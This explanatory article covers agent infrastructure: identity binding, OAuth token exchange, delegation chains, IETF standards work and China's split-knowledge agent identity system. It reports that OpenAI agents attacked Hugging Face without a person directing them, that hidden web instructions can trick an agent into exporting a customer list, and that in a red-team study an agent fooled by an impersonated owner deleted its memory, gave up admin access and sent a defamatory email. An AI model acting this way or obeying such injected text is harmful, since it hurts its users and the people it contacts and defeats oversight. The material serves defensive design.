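# Agent infrastructure: tracing AI agents to responsible parties, giving them channels, and remedying the harm they do

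## What agent infrastructure is and why it is proposed

Agent infrastructure is the set of technical systems and shared protocols that sit outside AI agents and shape how those agents deal with everyone else. It includes ways to trace an agent's actions to a person or company, separate routes for agents to reach a website, and ways to stop or undo an agent's actions. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, January 2025; later published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*) sets out the concept. Its definition excludes the memory systems and cloud computing that an agent needs to run, although agent infrastructure will often build on them.

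An AI agent is an AI system that plans and takes actions in the world, such as sending requests, running code or paying for things. An agent can book a flight on a website itself, whereas a chatbot answers its user, who decides what to do with the answer. Unlike ordinary software, an agent can work from instructions that leave out many details.

### The parties to an agent's action

In a hypothetical case, a user asks an agent to book one refundable hotel room for up to $200. The agent passes the job to a booking agent that another firm runs. The booking agent books two non-refundable rooms for $460, leaving the user with one room too many and a bill $260 over the limit.

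The user is the person or company on whose behalf an agent acts. An operator is the person or company that runs an agent, and this case has two operators, one for each agent. Neither operator has to have developed the AI model its agent uses. A counterparty is anyone or anything an agent deals with, such as a website, shop, bank, person or another agent. The booking agent is a counterparty of the first agent, and the hotel is a counterparty of the booking agent.

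The booking firm may run thousands of copies of its agent at once. Each running copy, with its own user, memory, tools and history, is an agent instance. One instance may have misread a message or been taken over by an attacker while the rest work properly, and a hotel that wants to block the faulty one has no reason to block them all. Chan and colleagues compare instances to the numbered processes an operating system tracks. An instance is a unit for record-keeping and need not match any piece of hardware, since one chip can serve many instances in a single batch.

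### Changing the surroundings as well as the agent

Most work on agent safety changes the agent itself. Developers fine-tune the model to follow instructions, filter its training data, or harden it against attackers who hide commands in web pages. Chan and colleagues call these system-level interventions and compare them to driver training. In this analogy, agent infrastructure corresponds to traffic lights, roundabouts, emergency lanes and speed cameras, which make roads safer without making anyone a better driver.

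The case for agent infrastructure begins with doubt that training alone will make agents safe. In *You Should Work on Agent Infrastructure*, a short talk to alignment researchers, Chan gave two reasons for that doubt. Training may fail to generalise to situations that developers did not foresee, especially on long tasks that involve many other parties. Companies under competitive pressure may also release agents before they are safe enough. But an agent can do harm only by acting on its surroundings. To run a scam, it must reach a victim, keep up a conversation and arrange the transfer of money, so the scam fails if everyone refuses to deal with it.

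Refusing to deal with an agent protects people only if they can tell a bad agent from a good one, or an agent from a person. Chan called enforcement an important open question. He tentatively suggested that websites could repurpose their existing anti-bot software to block any agent that doesn't show a valid ID.

Filan extended the road comparison in *Alan Chan on Agent Infrastructure*, an interview from November 2024. He sorted road measures into those that make the situation clearer to drivers (bright lane markings), those that physically hold drivers back (speed bumps), and those that identify bad drivers afterwards (licence plates). Chan replied that clearer information helps only with agents that already tend to obey the law or respond to incentives, while identification helps even against badly behaved agents, because others can then avoid them. He suggested rate limits as an equivalent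 of speed bumps, since websites already cap requests to protect against floods of traffic. Chan thought work on the agent itself was useful and probably necessary, and he did not claim that these measures were more robust. He wanted a further layer in case that work fails or companies neglect it.

Infrastructure can also support efforts to make agents themselves safer. Browsers warn people about websites that do not encrypt their connections. Chan and colleagues imagine a certification system that would similarly warn agents away from other agents that lack certain safeguards, which would give developers a commercial reason to add them.

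Unlike a car with a licence plate, an agent may not remain a single thing. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) point out that someone can copy an agent, split it into diverging versions or merge it with another, and that an agent may exist for 20 milliseconds or 20 years.

Their article followed a workshop of 25 people from universities, AI companies, standards and regulatory bodies, and industry. Hadfield was also a senior author of the 2025 paper, so the article is not an independent endorsement. It describes an attack that took place between the original proposal and the summer of 2026, in which OpenAI agents targeted Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without a person directing them. The attack was eventually traced to OpenAI. Hadfield and colleagues worry that next time an attacker could cover its tracks, or an agent that no one operates could run on poorly monitored computers,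 leaving the injured party with no one to hold responsible.

Proponents also cite the growth of automated traffic. Cloudflare's *Content Independence Day, one year on* (2026) puts non-human traffic at more than half of all internet traffic. Cloudflare, which delivers and filters traffic for websites, presents this as a threshold for agents. But non-human traffic includes crawlers, the programs that collect web pages in bulk. In June 2026, 52% of the crawler requests whose purpose Cloudflare could identify were made to collect training material for AI models. So although the figure is good evidence of automation, it is weak evidence of how many agents are acting for users.

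Agent infrastructure is also proposed for commercial reasons. NIST, the US standards agency, started an initiative on agent standards in February 2026 because agents' usefulness is limited by how well they can interact with outside systems. It expects a fragmented market and slow adoption if people lack confidence in agents' reliability and there are no common ways to connect them.

### The nine kinds of infrastructure

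Chan and colleagues describe three functions of agent infrastructure. Attribution links actions, properties and other information to particular agents, users or other parties. Interaction infrastructure shapes how agents deal with their counterparties. Response infrastructure detects harmful actions and remedies them. They list nine kinds of infrastructure under these functions, and the last column of the table below applies each kind to the invented hotel booking.

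| Function | Kind | What it does | In the hotel case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution | Identity binding | Verifies a legal identity and links it to an agent or its actions | The hotel can find out, directly or through an intermediary, which firm stands behind the booking agent |
| Attribution | Certification | Makes, checks and revokes claims about an agent | The first agent uses only booking agents whose spending controls an auditor has checked |
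| Attribution | Agent IDs | Give each instance a unique identifier, which can carry further information | The hotel's records and the first agent's records point to the same copy of the booking agent |
| Interaction | Agent channels | Separate agent traffic from other traffic at a digital service | The hotel takes agents' bookings through their own interface, with their own rules |
| Interaction | Oversight layers | Detect when an action needs review and let someone intervene | The user receives a question before any payment above $200 goes out |
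| Interaction | Inter-agent communication | Gives agents common rules and systems for exchanging messages | "Refundable" reaches the booking agent as a fixed field that it cannot overlook |
| Interaction | Commitment devices | Enforce agreements between agents | The booking firm's fee stays in escrow until the booking matches the request |
| Response | Incident reporting | Collects reports of harmful events and acts on them | The first agent reports the faulty booking to a body that can investigate |
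| Response | Rollbacks | Void or undo an action | The hotel cancels both rooms and returns the money |

Chan and colleagues call the catalogue incomplete. It also leaves out diffuse effects such as mass unemployment, which don't come from a single action that could be traced or reversed.

### Keys, signatures, certificates and tokens

Several of these systems depend on tools that already protect banking and web browsing. The basic tool is a key pair, two mathematically linked values that software generates together. The owner keeps one value, the private key, secret and gives the other, the public key, to anyone who wants it.

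The owner of a key pair can make a digital signature. The US cybersecurity agency CISA explains the steps in its guide *Understanding Digital Signatures*. The sender's software first reduces the message to a hash, a short string of fixed length that changes completely if anyone alters the message. It then transforms the hash with the private key to produce the signature. The recipient's software computes its own hash of the message and uses the public key to check that hash against the signature. If the check succeeds, the holder of the private key signed the message and nobody has changed it since.

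A signature does not keep a message secret, according to NIST's glossary entry for *digital signature*. It also does not show that the message's contents are correct. If the booking agent signs an order for two rooms, the hotel can prove which key signed it, but not whether the user wanted the rooms. CISA warns that the method also depends almost entirely on how well the owner guards the private key. Anyone who steals the key can sign in the owner's name.

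A public key does not show who owns it, so a fraudster can publish one under the name of a well-known hotel. A certificate guards against this by tying the key to its owner in a signed document. The signer is a certificate authority, a third party that both sides trust, which first checks the owner's identity. One definition in NIST's entry for *certificate* adds that the document must name the authority that issued it and give the period for which it is valid. CISA compares certificates to driver licences.

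Chan and colleagues use "certification" more broadly. A certificate for an agent might state which tools the agent can reach, how much autonomy its user has authorised, or what it does with sensitive data. The signature shows who made the claim, but the claim's reliability depends on how carefully the signer checked it, and some properties of an agent are very hard to check.

An access token is a string that stands for a particular permission with a particular lifetime. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012), the standard behind many "allow this app to access your account" screens, gives the example of a woman who wants a printing service to fetch her photos from a photo-sharing site. She logs in to a server trusted by the photo site and approves the request. The server issues a token to the printing service, which presents it to get the photos and never sees her password.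 *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, Parecki and Lodderstedt, 2026), a draft successor, keeps this design and makes tokens short-lived to limit the damage if one leaks.

A token's scope is what it allows an application to do, such as read an account but not change it. OAuth defines no scopes and leaves them to each service or to extensions of the standard. In the hotel case, a token with the scope "make bookings" would have allowed both room bookings. To stop them, the service would have needed to define and enforce scopes for price, number of rooms and refund terms. Tokens also belong to particular services. Chan and colleagues note that a token cannot link an agent's actions on one site to its actions on another, or a sub-agent to the agent that created it.

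### What a lone adopter gains

Some of the nine kinds of agent infrastructure are useful even if few companies adopt them. Chan and colleagues include oversight layers and rollbacks in this group, because both help with a malfunctioning agent. An operator could, for example, add a spending check to its agent without anyone else's cooperation. Agent IDs, by contrast, are useful only if other parties recognise them, and two agents can talk only if they share a protocol. A company short of money or staff might therefore start with the kinds that need no partners, though Chan and colleagues take no firm position on priorities. They also suggest that some kinds can wait for more capable agents. Commitment devices, for instance, are most useful once agents can negotiate complex agreements and carry them out.

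The line between the two groups is not sharp. A lone adopter can roll back an agent's actions only within its own systems. A company can restore its own files after an agent damages them, but the user in the hotel case cannot reverse the booking without the hotel. Conversely, a large company can impose one protocol and one set of IDs on all its own agents, much as it can put all its employees on Slack, and get some of the benefit before anyone outside agrees to use them.

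By mid-2026 the three functions had reached different stages. Attribution had come closest to a common approach, with identity credentials made for agents, but compliance was patchy. Some popular agents ignored even robots.txt, the file in which a website's owner lists pages that automated visitors should leave alone. For interaction, companies had begun to rely on shared protocols when their agents worked across organisations, such as the Model Context Protocol, which connects agents to tools and data, Agent2Agent, which carries messages between agents, and the Agent Payments Protocol. Systems for detecting and remedying harm were less mature. Most monitoring still ran inside individual companies' systems, and common standards for recording what agents do were only starting to appear.

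Even with all of these systems in place, someone would still have to decide who pays when an agent causes a loss. Chan and colleagues describe infrastructure as a platform for policies and norms, and say directly that linking an agent to a legal identity does not determine who is liable for what the agent does. Similarly, having a mechanism for undoing an action does not settle when anyone should use it. Good records of the hotel booking might show that the first agent passed on the $200 limit and that the booking agent disregarded it. Whether the user, one of the two operators or the hotel should bear the $460 would still depend on contracts and the law.

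## Tracing an agent's action to a responsible person or company

Before anyone can decide who should bear the $460 in the hotel case, they have to establish who did what. This takes two links, one from the action to an agent (this copy of the booking agent placed this order) and one from the agent to a legal person (this firm runs that agent). He, Shan and colleagues argue in *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026) that a court then joins the two. They describe a national identity system for agents in China, and some of them work for the bodies that run it.

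Suppose the hotel has only the link from agent to person. A register shows that the booking firm runs thousands of agents, but the hotel's own records show only that an order arrived at 14:02. The firm can deny that any of its agents sent the order, and the hotel cannot prove otherwise. If the hotel has only the link from action to agent, it can show that the same key signed both room orders and refuse the next order signed with it, but it does not know whom to bill.

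How precisely an action can be linked to an agent depends on whether the agent proves its identity once when it connects, with every request, or in every message. He and colleagues use the term "accountability surface" for the set of actions that leave a verified record of which agent took them. A check at connection would show that the booking agent visited the hotel's system, while a check on every request would tie it to each of the two orders. More frequent checks also make revocation take effect sooner, because a service detects a cancelled credential at the next request. But they reduce privacy, because each service can link more of what an agent does over time.

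### Identity binding and agent IDs

Identity binding links an agent to a person or company. Chan and colleagues divide it into two steps. The first is to authenticate a legal identity, for example by checking a passport or a company's registration. The second is to link that identity to an agent, to one instance of the agent or to its actions, for example by recording the agent's public key under the company's name.

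Banks already authenticate their customers because the law requires it, and many other services make users log in. But a login may lead only to a pseudonym and a throwaway email address. Chan and colleagues found no comparable system for two agents dealing directly with each other, or for parties other than the user who take on some responsibility, such as an insurer. Even when an agent's messages carry its user's identity as attached data, someone can strip the data out.

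Binding can involve several parties at once. When an employee uses an agent at work, the employee, the manager who reviews the agent's actions and the employer might each be partly responsible. A binding gives investigators a place to start, even if the party it identifies turns out not to be fully responsible.

The hotel may know which firm runs an agent without knowing which of the firm's thousands of copies made the booking. An agent ID identifies the specific copy. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposed such IDs and compared them to aircraft identifiers, which identify a particular Boeing 747 but can also lead to information about other 747s. By looking up the ID, the hotel might find the agent's safety certifications and a contact who could shut it down. According to the paper, IDs are most warranted where a system could have a large effect, such as when it moves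 money or contacts people.

An ID alone doesn't prove an agent's identity, since any agent could give another's ID. The agent must also prove that it holds a key belonging to that ID.

### Impersonation and delegation

Many agents use their user's credentials to access a service, so they have no identity of their own there. *Your Agent Is Impersonating You* (Darinor, 2026) gives the example of an agent that opens a company's customer database with an employee's access token. If hidden instructions on a web page trick the agent into exporting the customer list at 2 a.m., the logs record a permitted export by the employee, with no sign that software did it.

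An agent impersonates a user when it receives the user's rights and the service cannot distinguish between the two. In delegation, the agent keeps its own identity, and the service can identify it as acting for the user. If an employee's agent wrongly exports data, delegation gives the employee some evidence that the agent did it, and lets the company cut off the agent without locking out the employee.

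Impersonation and other makeshift arrangements seem to be common. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites figures showing that only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as identities in their own right. Another 45.6% run agents on shared API keys, which are fixed secret strings that a program presents to a service, and the rest let agents use credentials made for people. A shared key can be worse for attribution than impersonation, because the log may identify neither the user nor the agent.

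In an October 2025 paper on agent identity, the OpenID Foundation, which maintains widely used login standards, recommended that delegated authority replace impersonation. A mechanism for this had existed since January 2020, when the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, published RFC 8693, *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*. It lets a program trade one token for another that records both the user and the party acting for the user.

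### A token exchange in the hotel case

Suppose the hotel and both operators trust the same authorisation server, the system that issues tokens. The user has logged in and approved the first agent, which holds a token for her. The first agent passes the job and the token to the booking agent, which then sends the authorisation server a request with the following fields.

| Field | Content in the hotel case | Purpose |
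|---|---|---|
| grant_type | The standard's label for a token exchange | Distinguishes the request from a new login |
| subject_token | The token that the first agent holds for the user | Shows whom the booking agent wants to act for |
| subject_token_type | Access token | Lets the server know how to read the subject token |
| actor_token | The booking agent's own credential | Shows who wants to act |
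| actor_token_type | Signed token | Lets the server know how to read the actor token |
| audience | The hotel's reservation service | Limits where the new token will work |
| scope | Make bookings | Limits what the new token allows |

The server checks that both tokens are valid and decides whether to allow the exchange. The user's token may include a "may_act" claim, which lists a party entitled to act for her. (A claim is a single statement inside a token.) If the server agrees, it returns a new signed token with an expiry time. The part that records the parties looks like this:

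```
{
  "sub": "user",
  "act": {
    "sub": "booking-agent",
    "act": { "sub": "first-agent" }
  }
}
```

The outer "sub" (for subject) identifies the user. The outer "act" (for actor) identifies the booking agent, which is making the current request, and the "act" nested inside it identifies the first agent, which had the job before. A third agent would add another layer. If the booking agent had left out its actor token, the server could have issued a token that named only the user. RFC 8693 permits this and includes an example, so adopting the standard does not by itself end impersonation.

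RFC 8693 instructs services to decide on access by looking at the user and the current actor, and to treat earlier actors in the nested record as information only. A hotel that follows the standard would therefore ignore any distrust of the first agent when deciding whether to accept the booking. The agents also don't sign the earlier entries, so the hotel has to trust that the server recorded them correctly. And the token doesn't include the instruction to book one refundable room for up to $200. An investigator could use it to trace the booking from the hotel to both agents and the user, but not to find out which agent dropped the limit.

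*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) extends this family of standards with more information about the agent. The first of its three tokens identifies the user, as in an ordinary login. The second describes the agent, including its identifier, capabilities and limits. The third, a delegation token, refers to the other two and states what the user has authorised the agent to do. A counterparty that checks all three can trace the request to a real user and confirm that this user authorised this particular agent.

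Users tend to give permission in ordinary language, which software cannot reliably enforce. South and colleagues therefore propose translating it into structured access rules, which could set the limits that a bare "make bookings" scope lacks. The translation could be wrong, but a person can inspect a written rule before the agent acts, and an investigator can read it afterwards.

Asking the user to confirm each step would be safer still, but it is slow. The OpenID Foundation's paper relies on a method that asks the user for approval through a separate channel. Otsuka and colleagues object that this method cannot keep up with agents that act faster than people can answer.

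### Where the chain breaks

The hotel case has one handover between agents, and longer chains are harder to check. Each handover should narrow the authority passed on. For example, a first agent with permission to book and cancel rooms might pass on only the permission to book one. Otsuka and colleagues judge that OAuth handles a single handover well, but they found no deployed standard for verifying a chain of several. The nested "act" claims provide a format for recording such a chain, but they don't give a hotel a way to check that every handover was legitimate.

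Some handovers may not use OAuth. Sweeney, an engineer who commented on an IETF proposal for audit records, noted that agents also reach services through cookies, API keys and custom session tokens. A chain that passes through one of these can lose its history at that point. In the Chinese system, sub-agents that share their parent's connection to the system inherit its link to a legal person without registering separately. An investigator can still find the responsible person, but may be unable to tell the parent's actions from the sub-agent's.

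#### One program, many copies

An "act" claim can only be as precise as the name the server puts in it. In a draft submitted to the IETF, McGuinness (2026) says that an agent platform usually registers with OAuth as a single client and runs many agents under that one identifier, one for each session or task. A service that receives their tokens can identify only the platform. If the booking firm works this way, the hotel cannot block the faulty copy without blocking all the others. McGuinness proposes that an "agent attester" authenticate each instance and add claims about it to the token.

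Even a correct instance identifier does not show what is running behind it. Otsuka and colleagues separate the identity of a model (its trained weights), of an agent (the model plus its instructions and tools), and of a workload (the process now running on a machine). Existing tools are best at identifying workloads. They can show that a trusted process sent the request, but not what the process will do next. In *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026) warn that an operator could register an agent, build up a good reputation and then secretly swap in a different model. They propose comparing the agent's behaviour over time with a stored profile. This might detect a crude swap, but agents also change their behaviour for innocent reasons, such as new instructions.

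#### Agents that people host themselves

A company that hosts agents can vouch for each copy it runs. But when someone runs an agent on a home computer, that person controls both the agent and any software that would vouch for it. A counterparty can check that a registered key signed the request, but must trust the owner about which program used the key. Identity binding still helps, because the owner can register the agent's key under a verified name, as the Chinese system requires for each agent. An owner who intends harm has no reason to register, so attribution then depends on services refusing unregistered agents or on ordinary detective work.

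#### Stolen credentials and hijacked agents

Many OAuth tokens work for whoever holds them. Flanagan (2026), in *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become*, compares them to cash. If a thief takes the booking agent's token and books ten rooms, the record points to the booking firm. One remedy is to bind the token to a private key, so that the agent must prove it holds the key each time it uses the token. A thief then needs both the token and the key to pass as the agent. OAuth's DPoP mechanism does this, and the IETF's OAuth group discussed an alternative in September 2026.

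Key binding does nothing to stop an attacker who manipulates the agent instead of stealing its credential. The agent in Darinor's example uses a valid credential on the right machine. Even a perfect delegation record would show that the agent made the export for the employee but omit the web page that caused it.

#### An agent that mistakes who is instructing it

The chain can also start with someone impersonating the agent's owner. For *Agents of Chaos* (February 2026), Shapira, Wendler and colleagues gave several agents email accounts, chat access and control of their own virtual machines, and invited twenty AI researchers to try to break them over two weeks. One researcher impersonated Chris, the owner of an agent called Ash, by changing their display name on the chat service Discord. In the channel where they had already been talking, Ash checked the permanent user ID behind the name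 and refused. The researcher then opened a new private channel, where Ash had no record of the earlier conversation and accepted the researcher as Chris. On the researcher's instructions, Ash deleted the files that held its memory and configuration, and handed over administrative access.

Another researcher later used the same trick to have Ash send a defamatory message about a supposed emergency to its full mailing list. Recipients could have correctly traced the email to Ash and Ash to Chris, but this would have led them to the wrong person, because Chris had not asked for the message.

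The study shows that this can happen but doesn't measure how often. Several researchers had tried to impersonate the owner and failed before one succeeded, and the setup went against the software's security advice to keep strangers out of an agent's chat channels. Shapira and colleagues suggest storing the owner's permanent user ID in the agent's instructions, but add that this is harder for agents that work across many services, where no stable ID may exist. Having the user sign instructions would be a more general fix, since someone who copies the user's display name still couldn't produce the user's signature.

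#### A straw person

Someone who plans to misuse an agent can pay another person to register it, or set up a company with no assets. Every signature then checks out, but the trail ends at a real legal person who knew little and cannot pay. He et al. concede that their system is meant to reach a "definite" person, who may not be the responsible one. Better cryptography would not help, because the false statement enters the system before anyone signs. The trail would give investigators a straw person to question, but they would still have to follow the money, as they do with shell companies today.

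### The IETF's November 2026 meeting

Several of these problems came up at the IETF meeting in San Francisco in November 2026, where the OAuth group held a joint session with WIMSE, a group that works on identities for running software. According to Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, participants discussed whether an OAuth client identifier stands for a piece of software or for one running instance of it. People who work on these standards have not always been precise about the difference. It matters when an agent creates a sub-agent, because someone has to decide what a service should learn about each. Flanagan cautions that a service may not need an identity at all, since it can check that an agent has authority to act without knowing who granted that authority.

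The groups had many proposals to choose from. IETF (2026) minutes from a June meeting of the OAuth group list seven drafts on delegation alone, and record the question of whether to combine them or whether it was "way too early". Flanagan (2026) notes in *Do We Need New Protocols, or Better Architecture?* that by December two independent proposals for authorising agents were both called AAuth. One would extend OAuth, and the other had become an input to work at the OpenID Foundation.

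A third proposal, AIMS, is designed to avoid new protocols. In June its supporters argued that agents are simply workloads and that existing standards already cover much of what they need, according to minutes of the WIMSE group (IETF, 2026). IDPro's *Assembly Required* explains that the draft uses one existing OAuth method for agents that act for a user, another for agents that act on their own, and token exchange to manage what a token allows. In April, Otsuka and colleagues found that the draft's security sections were still unwritten. The WIMSE group has since taken up the work.

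The most direct attempt to connect the whole chain was a session called AUDIT, which Kühlewind (2026) proposed in May in *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*. System logs, tracing tools and authorisation systems each capture part of an agent's activity, but no common method connects what the user wanted, who delegated to whom, what permissions applied at the time and what the agent did. Kühlewind calls for a shared format for audit records and a way to pass identifying context along with each request, so that records at different companies can be matched. That could help in the hotel case, where the user, two operators and the hotel would each hold a different part of the record.

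AUDIT was a "birds of a feather" session, which the IETF's *Birds of a Feather (BOF)* page describes as an initial discussion of a topic. Its agenda ruled out presentations of draft solutions and set aside half an hour for open discussion of the proposed group's scope and charter. The session therefore could not choose a technical design, and creating a working group would require separate approval from the IETF's leadership. Flanagan describes the joint OAuth and WIMSE session as a discussion of assumptions, too. The meeting produced no standard for agent identity or delegation chains.

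### Is attribution the only route to a legal remedy?

He and colleagues compare four ways of holding agents accountable: watching what agents do, giving them public reputations, preventing harmful actions, and tracing actions to a legal person. They conclude that only tracing carries legal force. Watching an anonymous agent, however closely, doesn't identify anyone to sue, damaging its reputation doesn't compensate the victim, and prevention always misses some cases. They limit this claim to actions with legal consequences, such as fraud or breach of contract, and regard the other three methods as useful complements.

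The argument is convincing for victims who have no prior relationship with anyone involved. A person who loses savings to a scam agent, or a company whose servers an unknown agent has broken into, cannot sue until they identify a defendant.

The argument is weaker in ordinary commerce. The user in the hotel case knows who runs her agent because she signed up for it, and she may be able to claim against that operator under their contract without tracing the order through the booking agent. The hotel might also refund her, or her card company might reverse the payment. He and colleagues could reply that the operator, hotel and card company are all identified legal persons, but she knows them through normal business dealings and needs no agent ID or delegation chain to find them.

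Attribution is also not enough to win a case, because it doesn't establish liability. Otsuka and colleagues found in April 2026 that no jurisdiction had set up a liability framework for autonomous agents. General contract and negligence law still applies, but courts would have to work out how. The injured party also needs evidence of what went wrong, which requires the monitoring that He and colleagues consider insufficient by itself. If the first operator blames the booking firm for the $460, the user will need the messages between the two agents as well as the names of the companies that ran them.

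## Keeping users private while keeping them accountable

The messages and names that would settle the hotel dispute also show where the user was going, when, and how much she could spend. Nobody knows in advance which bookings will go wrong, so an attribution system has to keep records on everyone. The records used to find a wrongdoer can therefore also expose every other user's travel plans, health problems or job search.

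*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends unique, verifiable identifiers for agents. Some designs use extensive checks to establish who is behind an agent. *Binding Agent ID* (2025), for example, would check the operator's biometrics and manage identities on a blockchain. According to He and colleagues, a system can tie an agent to a legal person without telling the businesses the agent deals with who that person is.

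### How services can link one person's activity

Flanagan imagines a traveller whose agent looks for a flight that suits her medical condition, fits her budget and gets her to a job interview without her employer finding out. Ordinary web tracking might show that she visited several airline sites. The agent's requests could also reveal her condition, her budget and her plan to change jobs, because an agent needs details of what its user wants and may pass them on.

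The danger grows if the agent uses the same identifier everywhere. An airline may know only the dates, a clinic only the condition and a recruiter only the application. If all three recorded the same agent ID, anyone who obtained their records could match them, a property called linkability. In Ramil and colleagues' set notation, an agent has a partial identity in each domain where it operates, and its total identity is the union of these partial identities. The matched records can identify the traveller even if none of them contains a name, because an agent that books one household's appointments soon reveals whose agent it is.

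Removing identifiers would not make agents' activity private. *Network-Level Prompt and Trait Leakage in Local Research Agents* (2025) describes an attack by someone who can watch an agent's encrypted traffic but cannot read it. The attacker collects prompts and the sequence of web domains an agent visits in response to each, then trains a model on these examples to infer a victim's prompt from the domains the victim's agent visits. Patterns over many sessions also reveal the victim's lasting traits. This kind of traffic analysis is outside the scope of He and colleagues' identity system.

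### Credentials that the user holds

A European digital identity wallet lets people hold their own credentials and choose which facts to show, which is called selective disclosure. One common technique uses standard hashes and signatures. The issuer combines each fact about the user, such as her name or that she is over 18, with a random number, hashes each combination and signs the list of hashes. When a hotel asks for proof of age, the wallet sends the signed list, the one relevant fact and its random number. The hotel recomputes the hash, finds it in the list and checks the issuer's signature. The random numbers prevent the hotel from testing guesses about the facts behind the other hashes.

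Selective disclosure lets a user hide facts about herself, but it does not always prevent others from linking her transactions. EU law forbids issuers from obtaining data that would let them track a user's transactions without her authorisation. But He et al. point out that the credential formats planned for the wallets carry the same issuer signature every time the user shows them. If a hotel passed that signature to the issuer, the issuer could recognise it and learn where she had stayed. Two hotels could also compare signatures to link her stays. Single-use credentials would prevent the hotels from doing this, but an issuer that kept copies could still recognise each one.

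He and his colleagues helped build a rival system, but their criticism of wallets as a tool for accountability is reasonable. A user can refuse to disclose anything, and she may be unavailable when a court wants to know who she is. She also cannot sensibly decide what to reveal in each of the thousands of transactions her agent might make. A hotel could refuse agents whose users withhold their names, but it would then have to collect every guest's name to find the few who cause trouble.

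### China's national identity layer

Under identity escrow, a third party holds the user's identity and releases it only under set conditions. A Chinese version, described by He and colleagues in July 2026, uses a mechanism they call split-knowledge binding. One government body knows who the user is, another knows which agents are hers, and neither knows both.

The identity half comes from an existing online service of the Ministry of Public Security. The rules for that service took effect on 15 July 2025 and made its use voluntary, as Huang (2025) reported for the Chinese news outlet Caixin. The State Information Center, a public institution under China's economic planning agency, holds the link to the agent. An individual registers an agent as follows:

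1. The user opens the Center's application, which sends her to the ministry's service for an identity check that includes her face.
2. The ministry confirms to the Center that she is a real person and supplies a reference number, but not her name. Any other service would receive a different number for her.
3. The Center gives her a digital identifier. She installs its connector, a program through which her agents reach the identity system, on her own computer or cloud account.
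4. Her agent creates a key pair and registers the public key. The Center issues a credential that ties the key to her digital identifier and contains neither her name nor the reference number.
5. When the agent contacts a service that demands proof, the connector uses the credential to generate a fresh proof that a verified person stands behind the agent. The service checks the proof and keeps a record of it.

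Companies follow a different route, through the state's business register, since their identities are mostly public anyway.

| Party | What it holds | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Ministry of Public Security | The reference number and the user's legal identity | Any link to her agents |
| State Information Center | The reference number, her digital identifier, and her agents' keys and addresses | Her legal identity |
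| China Internet Network Information Center (CNNIC) | The directory of agents' addresses and public keys | Any link to the user |
| A hotel or other service | Records of the agent's verified requests | The reference number and the user's legal identity |

To trace an agent, a legal authority first compels the State Information Center to hand over the reference number. It then compels the ministry to match that number to a person, so only the authority can link the agent to that person.

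This protects users from businesses, since a hotel that never receives a user's name cannot sell or leak it. A thief who broke into one of the two government databases would get only half of the link. But services can still compare their records of an agent, because its public address is the same everywhere. The State Information Center can also group all of one person's agents into a single profile without knowing that person's name.

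#### One state can compel both agencies

He and colleagues admit that the separation is institutional, not cryptographic. Laws and procedures require the agencies to refuse improper requests, but the software does not enforce this. Both agencies belong to the same state, and Chinese authorities can lawfully compel both.

The design also makes abuse hard to detect. Each agency may log its own step, but no oversight body can currently combine the logs to reconstruct a trace. Neither agency notifies the person traced. He et al. count the two paper trails among the system's protections, but the trails will deter little abuse unless someone has the power to compare them. The researchers propose an independent oversight body, regular reviews of when tracing is allowed, and published statistics, but they don't describe any of these as part of the existing system.

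They raise the strongest objection themselves, which is that the system could amount to a state register of agents that offers privacy only from businesses. They reply that registration is voluntary, businesses never receive names and neither agency can identify anyone alone. They conclude that the design is defensible only where there are credible limits on the tracing authority, and decline to judge whether China meets that condition. The first author runs a company with a stake in the joint venture that operates the platform, so their admissions are more persuasive than their assurances, which outsiders cannot check because the system is closed. Registration could also become less voluntary in practice, since users will feel more pressure to register as more services demand proof.

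This privacy also makes it harder for victims to recover their losses. A hotel with an unpaid $460 bill must start a legal process to find out who owns the agent. The hotel may never recover its money if authorities trace agents only for serious crimes, but tracing agents over every bill that small would make tracing routine, which is the gradual expansion that He and colleagues warn about.

#### Did it launch?

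He and colleagues said in July that the system was working in internal tests and would open to the public in the third quarter of 2026. It is unclear whether it did. No public report of a launch appears to have come out by early December, and the July paper contains no usage figures.

A separate Chinese agent identity platform, from CNNIC and Alibaba Cloud, did go online, but it is not evidence that the split-knowledge system launched. IT168's *阿里云联合中国互联网络信息中心推出国内首个智能体可信基础设施平台* (2026), a news report from 9 October, says the platform relies on the domain name system, certificates and a tamper-resistant log of registrations. The report does not name the Ministry of Public Security or the State Information Center among the participants, and it does not mention splitting a user's identity between agencies. China also released agent interconnection standards in June, partly to address weak identity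 management, according to SESEC's *China will Accelerate Agentic AI Standardization* (2026), but these are not evidence of a launch either.

### Requiring several parties to unmask someone

A cryptographic threshold scheme protects the user's identity mathematically, rather than through the agencies' promise to refuse improper requests. It encrypts the identity and divides the power to decrypt it among *n* parties, at least *k* of whom must cooperate.

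In the simplest version, with *k* = 2, someone draws a random straight line that crosses the vertical axis at the secret number and gives each party a different point on the line. Any two parties can combine their points to find the line, and therefore the secret, but one party alone learns nothing because lines through its point can cross the axis anywhere. For a larger *k*, the scheme uses a curve that takes *k* points to determine. More elaborate schemes let the parties decrypt a message together without assembling the whole key in one place.

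In a threshold scheme, five bodies might each hold a share of a key, with any three able to unmask a user together. An official who controls two of them learns nothing, and three refusals block a trace. Such a scheme would resist abuse better than the one designed by He and colleagues, as they concede. They say they did not use one because it would have meant rebuilding the national identity service, which already returned reference numbers in place of names. A threshold scheme also requires many institutions to look after their shares for years, and a legitimate investigation could fail if too few of them were available.

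But the mathematics cannot make the five bodies independent. He and colleagues expect a state would appoint them in practice. A government that can order three of them to cooperate can still identify any user. The scheme protects users from that government only if at least three of the bodies can safely refuse, perhaps because they are in other countries.

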